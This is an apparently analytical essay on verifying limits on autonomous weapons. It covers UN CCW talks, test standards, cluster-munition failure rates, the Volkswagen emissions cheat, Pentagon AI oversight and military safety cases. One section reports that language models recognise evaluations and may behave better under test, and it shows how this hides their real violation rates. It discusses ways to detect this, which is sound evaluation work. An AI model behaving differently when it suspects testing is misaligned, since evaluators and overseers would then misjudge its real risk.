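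How much a hidden second fleet matters depends on what the limit is for. If two neighbouring states want to keep patrol drones from starting a war by mistake, only the drones at the border need the limit, because munitions in storage will not cross the border accidentally. If the limit is meant to prevent a surprise attack, a hidden fleet defeats that purpose, and inspecting the declared fleet will not help.

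### The text that the UN experts agreed

No treaty exists for these methods to support. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also includes the mine protocol. On September 4, 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a report containing elements of a possible instrument. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries were involved.

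The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements a week later, according to an automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements characterise lethal autonomous weapons, affirm that the law of war applies to them and require human judgement and control. They also include measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. In den Bosch did not mention inspections, exchanges of test results or numerical thresholds.

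In another UN transcript, from the group's last day, Turkey's delegate said that each state would conduct the legal reviews mentioned in paragraph 37 in line with its own obligations. The delegate also said that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, and that the references to human control set no new legal standard. This is one government's reading, but a state could cite it to refuse almost everything an inspector might ask for.

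On the same day, Robert in den Bosch explained that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", not on what its designers built it for. A munition with a mode for choosing its own targets would therefore seem to meet it even if the army always uses Limit B. This removes an easy excuse but makes verification harder. Inspectors can read a weapon's purpose in a manual, but to rule out a capability they would have to show that no setting or hidden mode provides it.

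He also distinguished between attacking a particular formation that a commander has picked out and attacking a class of targets, such as tanks, from which the weapon chooses. A munition could do either with the same software. The difference would be in the mission file, so inspectors would need to see the orders as well as the weapon.

### A mandate to "develop" but not to "negotiate"

Governments disagree about whether the elements should become binding. Russia's delegate at the UN meeting saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law of war, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Two rivals could then both claim to keep their weapons under human control but mean different things by it, and neither could show that the other had broken a rule.

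Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the elements, although its delegate complained that a few delegations had forced out important paragraphs at the last minute. China welcomed the report and asked for a next mandate that everyone could accept.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty. ICRC (2026) recommended keeping the agreed elements, banning autonomous weapons that directly target people, and restricting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ban and the restriction would make verification easier, at least in principle. Testers can put human figures in front of a weapon and see whether it attacks them, whereas there is no obvious test for sufficient human judgement. However, the owner could still retrain the weapon's target recogniser after the trial.

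The number of states backing a move to treaty negotiations grew from 42 in September 2025 (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report*) to more than 70 by August 2026, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the UN General Assembly on October 29. It also describes a proposal by Peru's ambassador for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, ending in a draft protocol.

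The review conference met in Geneva from November 16 and finished early on November 21. It works by consensus, so one government can block what all the others want. The Swiss broadcaster RTS reported that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from Israel also weakened the agreement.

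According to A News, the experts will work on an instrument through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity, A News reported. The mandate covers the implementation of the law of war as well as its application, so delegations could raise testing and evidence of compliance. But as long as major military powers reject even a commitment to negotiate rules, they are unlikely to accept foreign inspectors.

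### Steps that need no inspection

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. One model from the Cold War is the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies, whose ships kept nearly colliding. It established signals, rules of conduct and regular meetings to discuss incidents, but did not limit weapons or require either side to open its ships to inspectors.

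Rival states could begin with shared test standards. Two governments might agree on which kinds of jamming to use when testing Limit A, how to measure the munition's position independently, and how many flights are needed to support a given claim. Each would then test its own munitions on its own range and publish only whether they passed. A government could lie about the result, but its claim would have a definite meaning, unlike a claim that a weapon is "under appropriate human control." The mine protocol's failure rates have no such agreed test method.

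If a published standard states the jamming strength that a munition must withstand, an enemy knows to use a stronger jammer. Governments could publish the test method and keep the strength secret, but then outsiders could not tell a demanding test from an easy one.

Incident reporting addresses the more immediate danger that one side mistakes a malfunction for an attack. If a navigation failure sends a munition across a border, its owner could call an agreed number within minutes, give the munition's position and say that the warhead is locked. The neighbour would have only the caller's word, and a government could pass off a deliberate probe as an accident. It could probably do so once or twice, but nobody would believe a third such accident in a month. A sealed record of the kind Gubrud and Altmann proposed would make an honest report more convincing, because the caller could open the record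 of that one flight and show that the record existed before the complaint.

States can also publish their own rules, as the United States does with Directive 3000.09. Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk" because states give up nothing by making them. A public rule is a little more binding, since officials who break it have to explain themselves at home. Patell and Guest suggest that an updated directive could signal restraint, but warn that rivals might instead take it as a sign that Washington knows of new AI capabilities, and speed up their own programmes. The Pentagon's revision of the directive carries that risk whether or not the new text is public, but it can reassure rivals only if they can read it.

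## What passing a standard does not show

If two rival governments adopt the same test standard and one truthfully announces that its munition has passed, the other learns how one version performed in one set of trials. Neither government can tell from this result how the munition will perform after two years in a depot, or whether it behaved differently because someone was testing it. The result also doesn't cover legal duties that nobody has managed to express as a number, and its reliability depends on how well staff ran the trials and interpreted the report.

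### The M85 bomblet in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli-designed bomblet, smaller than a drinks can. A common type of artillery shell scatters 49 of them over a wide area. A bomblet that fails to explode can kill a farmer or a child years later, so the designers added a back-up fuze meant to destroy it seconds after landing if the main fuze fails. Armies that bought the M85 put its failure rate at about 1 percent.

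That figure came from trials in which crews fired shells onto a range, usually on hard, fairly level ground with little vegetation, then searched the area and counted the unexploded bomblets. The method was sound, and bomblets landing on such ground probably did fail about once in a hundred.

Israel fired shells carrying M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon during the 2006 war. In 2007, the bomb-disposal expert Colin King, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the charity Norwegian People's Aid published a study of individual strike sites, comparing the number of unexploded bomblets with the number the shells had carried. The study found a failure rate of about 10 percent, or roughly five duds per shell.

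Counting duds after a war is less exact than counting them on a test range. Residents and soldiers may have removed some before investigators arrived, which would make the estimate too low. Investigators are also more likely to hear about fields with many duds than about fields where everything exploded, which would make it too high. But the true rate could be 1 percent only if investigators had overlooked nine shells without duds for every shell that left five. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because if each bomblet had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, only about one shell in 7,500 would leave five or more duds.

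The difference more likely comes from the conditions. A bomblet that lands in soft soil or a bush may not hit hard enough to explode, and ammunition in a war may have spent years in storage and days on a truck. The back-up fuze also gave less protection than you would expect from multiplying the two failure rates, because both fuzes can fail together when a bomblet doesn't arm properly.

Some governments negotiating a ban on cluster munitions wanted to exempt models with low failure rates. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, contains no permitted failure rate. It exempts only weapons with certain design features, among them fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target. Design rules are reasonable when nobody trusts the measured failure rate. A rule that the hypothetical munition's approval check must run on a dedicated processor holds in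 dust and in clear air, whatever the trials found.

An army can also keep measuring the error rate after the weapon enters service. Showing that a figure is badly wrong takes far fewer observations than establishing a good one. Suppose an army believes that its munitions miss 1 percent of protected objects, and it checks the camera recordings of 100 encounters in the field. It would find four or more misses less than 2 percent of the time if the true rate were 1 percent, but more than 99 percent of the time if the true rate were 10 percent. This requires the munition to transmit its recordings before it explodes, and somebody to decide what each one shows.

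Such checks help outsiders only if somebody releases the results. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the latest public accuracy figures for Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in imagery, date from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. US forces have since used Maven to choose targets in Iran, and nobody outside the programme can tell whether it is now as accurate as the analysts. Shoker and Dorsey add that companies mostly evaluate language models in static settings, without the time pressure and hierarchy of a headquarters.

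### Software that recognises a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test. Regulators ran these tests on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. The software monitored speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running, and the steering wheel, which barely moves on rollers. The car used its exhaust controls fully when it detected a test but cut them back on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

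The emissions standard already had a number, a unit and an exact test method, so the kind of redrafting that fixed Limit C would not have helped. Attestation would not have helped either, because the tested cars and the customers' cars ran the same program. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. Their two Volkswagens emitted roughly five to 35 times the limit.

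A munitions supplier whose contract depends on a trial has the same motive. A munition could recognise a test range from its satellite position, or from the dummy warhead and extra radio transmitter that testers install. With an enforced guardrail, reviewers can look directly for code that does this. The code that checks an approval does not need to read the warhead type, so any line that reads it needs an explanation.

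A trained model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, and no single line of code would reveal that it had. In 2025 researchers and AI companies reported that advanced language models could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use well above chance. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, some models misbehaved more often, although the increases were mostly moderate. Evaluators still reported the problem in newer models in 2026.

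The effect on a measured failure rate is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a planning model complies with 5 percent of unlawful requests in real use. In trials it recognises a share r of the test requests and refuses all of those. Testers then measure

measured rate = (1 − r) × 5 percent

A model might violate its guardrails in 5 percent of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of the tests, they measure a violation rate of 1 percent. If it recognises all of them, they measure zero, and running more tests only increases confidence in the wrong figure.

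A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently. Its output may note that a scenario looks artificial, and the model may still act as it would otherwise. The findings also concern chatbots and software agents, whereas an image recogniser in a munition has no concept of a test. It can still make a similar error because of its training. If most of its pictures of ambulances came from one test range, it may have learned to rely on the gravel around them, and it would then do well on that range and badly elsewhere.

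After the diesel scandal, European regulators added emissions tests on ordinary roads, and armies can also make their tests resemble real use. Testers can launch munitions chosen at random from war stocks, without added equipment, at a site the developer has not seen. For a planning model, they can plant unlawful requests among a headquarters' ordinary work and compare how often the model complies with them and with similar requests in an openly labelled test. If it complies with 1 percent of the labelled requests and 5 percent of the planted ones, it behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, and the difference is a rough measure of how much.

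Planting test requests works less well for the most serious violations, because a request to attack a real hospital is hard to plant convincingly and dangerous if someone acts on it. Limits A and B are safer for these violations, since an outside check blocks the munition's command whether or not the model treats the situation as a test.

### Judgments in the law of war

Limit C expresses one legal duty, to spare protected people and objects, as a rate of recognition errors. Proportionality and precaution are harder to express this way. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The duty of precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose the weapon and moment that will spare civilians most, and to call off the attack if the facts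 change.

A cap on expected civilian deaths does not account for military advantage, so an attack can meet the cap and still be unlawful. Suppose two civilians live beside a bridge. On Monday an enemy armoured column is about to cross it and cut off a retreating brigade. By Friday the front has moved and the bridge hardly matters to either army. The expected harm is the same on both days, so the cap would allow both attacks or neither, but an attack that a commander could defend on Monday may be unlawful on Friday. To reflect the difference, a standard would need a common unit for civilian lives and military advantage, and no such unit exists.

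Testers cannot tell from a strike's outcome whether the decision to launch it was lawful, because lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available. A strike may have been lawful even if it killed several civilians, or reckless even if nobody died.

Shoker and Dorsey argue that converting such assessments into numerical thresholds narrows commanders' judgment and steers them towards the machine's choice. They also argue that the duty of precaution can grow as technology makes further precautions feasible, raising the standard by which lawyers assess an attack. A weapon could then keep passing a threshold written in 2026 after the law required more.

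The reply is that testers can observe much of what a careful commander does before deciding:

| Duty | What testers can check | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Whether the officer saw a recent image and a map of protected sites | Whether the evidence is good enough |
| Choose the means that spare civilians | Whether the planning software offers a smaller munition, another angle or a later time | Whether an alternative is feasible |
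| Call off the attack if the facts change | Seconds between the stop command and the abort | Whether the new facts require a stop |
| Avoid excessive harm | Whether an estimate of civilian harm existed before approval, and how such estimates compare with later investigations | Whether that harm is excessive |

Passing the checks in the middle column cannot show that an attack was lawful, but an army that fails them has little ground for claiming that its commanders exercised judgment. Wood and colleagues observe that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits on use usually matter more, so the checks have to cover the headquarters as well as the weapon.

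Armed forces already use estimates of civilian deaths to decide who must approve a strike, without treating those numbers as the law. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon, has said that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. A lawyer could still object to a strike expected to kill five. Software could enforce such a rule by sending every proposed strike above a set estimate to a more senior officer, and testers could verify that it never skips one. The danger is that officers come to assume any strike below the threshold is allowed.

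An accurate number can also measure the wrong thing. Shoker and Dorsey describe a Pentagon claim that, in an Army exercise, AI tools cut the time needed to validate information about a target's civilian surroundings by 97 percent. Nobody has verified the claim independently. Even if it is correct, it concerns speed, and testers would still have to check the accuracy of the validated information by comparing it with what was actually there.

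Comparing estimates of civilian harm with later investigations also takes staff. The Pentagon's centre for the protection of civilians shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, counted nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the 2026 war. Staff would have to match such reports to individual strikes before the army could tell whether its estimates were accurate.

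### The people who apply the standard

The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, describes how the Pentagon applies its own rules for AI. These are six "tenets" of responsible AI, which the deputy defence secretary set out in a May 2021 memo, and a 2022 plan that turned them into 64 lines of work. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in an article republished by KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo and lack the status of a department instruction.

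The ten projects in GAO's survey came from ten parts of the Pentagon, including the armed services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command. All ten had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. Four officials had reported a mismatch between their project's requirements and the tenets. EconoTimes takes this to mean that none of the requirements matched, while NPR's wording allows for a partial match.

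The survey covered only ten of the 378 projects that officials had counted by February 2026. It ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 put speed first, so it cannot show what that strategy changed. Officials on four projects had identified no operational risks. Some of these projects may be simple tools with little to go wrong, and in others nobody may have looked for risks.

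The evidence about the central office is firmer because it does not depend on a sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished as of April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, and four of the ten components told GAO that they had problems during the pause that more collaboration could have eased. Officials also thought they were unlikely to fill the central office's seven vacant posts during a reorganisation.

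Some projects lacked the means to apply the rules. According to the blog Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps told GAO that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force reported that it could not learn enough about the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models. A tester who cannot find out what a model was trained on cannot tell whether the test scenes were in its training data.

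The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by October 22, but that was only eight days after publication.

The Pentagon's independent testing office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, lost staff faster. Hegseth ordered the cut in May 2025, writing that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 staff and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the change could speed up fielding but that the Pentagon might lose its independent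 oversight.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gave the numbers of authorised civilian posts, which differ slightly from the number of people in them:

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The office has regained some of its posts, and cyber assessment, which matters most for attacks on software, has nearly recovered. The number of weapon programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, a drop that GAO attributes to several factors, including the staff cut. The average workload rose only from about three programmes per post before the cut to nearly four in January 2026, but the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside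 their expertise, or both. They saw a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls.

GAO found that the cut streamlined some processes, and the armed services still run their own trials. The office adds a reader who is not hoping for the weapon to pass. It takes some statistical training to notice that a report of 300 dives without a failure cannot support Limit B, and an officer responsible for an unfamiliar kind of weapon may accept the report.

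Other people or software could take over part of this work. Accredited laboratories already test cryptographic modules, and a computer can compare hashes or test a geofence on a million simulated routes overnight. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside technical experts. But War on the Rocks points out that Congress has yet to fund these plans and that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks from its suppliers, who benefit from good scores.

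### Safety cases

One way to consider these doubts during approval is to require a safety case, as the UK Ministry of Defence does for military equipment. Its Defence Standard 00-56 describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The supplier usually writes the argument, and an independent assessor looks for reasons to reject it.

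For Limit B, the top claim would be that the munition dives without a valid approval no more than once in 10,000 dives. The case then has to support everything on which that claim depends:

| Supporting claim | Evidence from the supplier | Objection an assessor might raise |
|---|---|---|
| The trials covered the conditions of use | 30,000 dives without a failure, a tenth of them in dust | Every munition came straight from the factory |
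| The munition behaves in war as it did in the trials | A review of the approval check's source code | The trial munitions carried a transmitter that war stock lacks |
| An approval stays attached to the right target | Trials with similar trucks close together | No truck ever passed behind a building |
| Somebody will notice if performance gets worse | A plan to review recordings from the field | The plan names nobody and has no budget |

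A tester who only follows the standard would record the 30,000 dives as a pass and stop there. The assessor of a safety case can refuse to accept its top claim until the supplier has launched munitions from old stock. A safety case for Limit C would probably lack evidence about unfamiliar ambulances, and an official who approved the munition anyway would have to sign a case that showed this gap.

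Safety cases are assessed somewhat less consistently than compliance with a technical standard, because two assessors can read the same argument and disagree about whether it is convincing. Numerical requirements were meant to prevent such disagreement. An army therefore needs a safety case that uses the numbers as evidence for particular claims and explains why they should apply in war. Neither the numbers nor the argument can establish whether a given attack would be proportionate, but the safety case can specify which decisions the system leaves to a commander and what information that commander will have.

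On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case that BAE Systems had helped to prepare and that was complete on paper. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. The safety case had missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. More than 40 percent of the hazards in BAE's work were still marked open, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without checking it properly. Those involved had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

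The review is strong evidence that a safety case can fail in the same way as an operator who approves every target does. It also suggests that a useful safety case needs an assessor who does not depend on the supplier or the programme manager for the next contract, has access to the weapon and the authority to order trials, and records objections and the answers to them in writing. Testers could plant false claims in a case, as they plant wrong targets for operators, to see whether the assessor finds them.

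This work requires expert time, and AI models change often. If a quarter of the 173 programmes on the US testing office's list released a new model every month, the office's 45 civilian staff would face about 520 revised cases a year on top of their other work. They could keep up only if suppliers identified the claims affected by each new version and assessors reread only those, spot-checking the rest.
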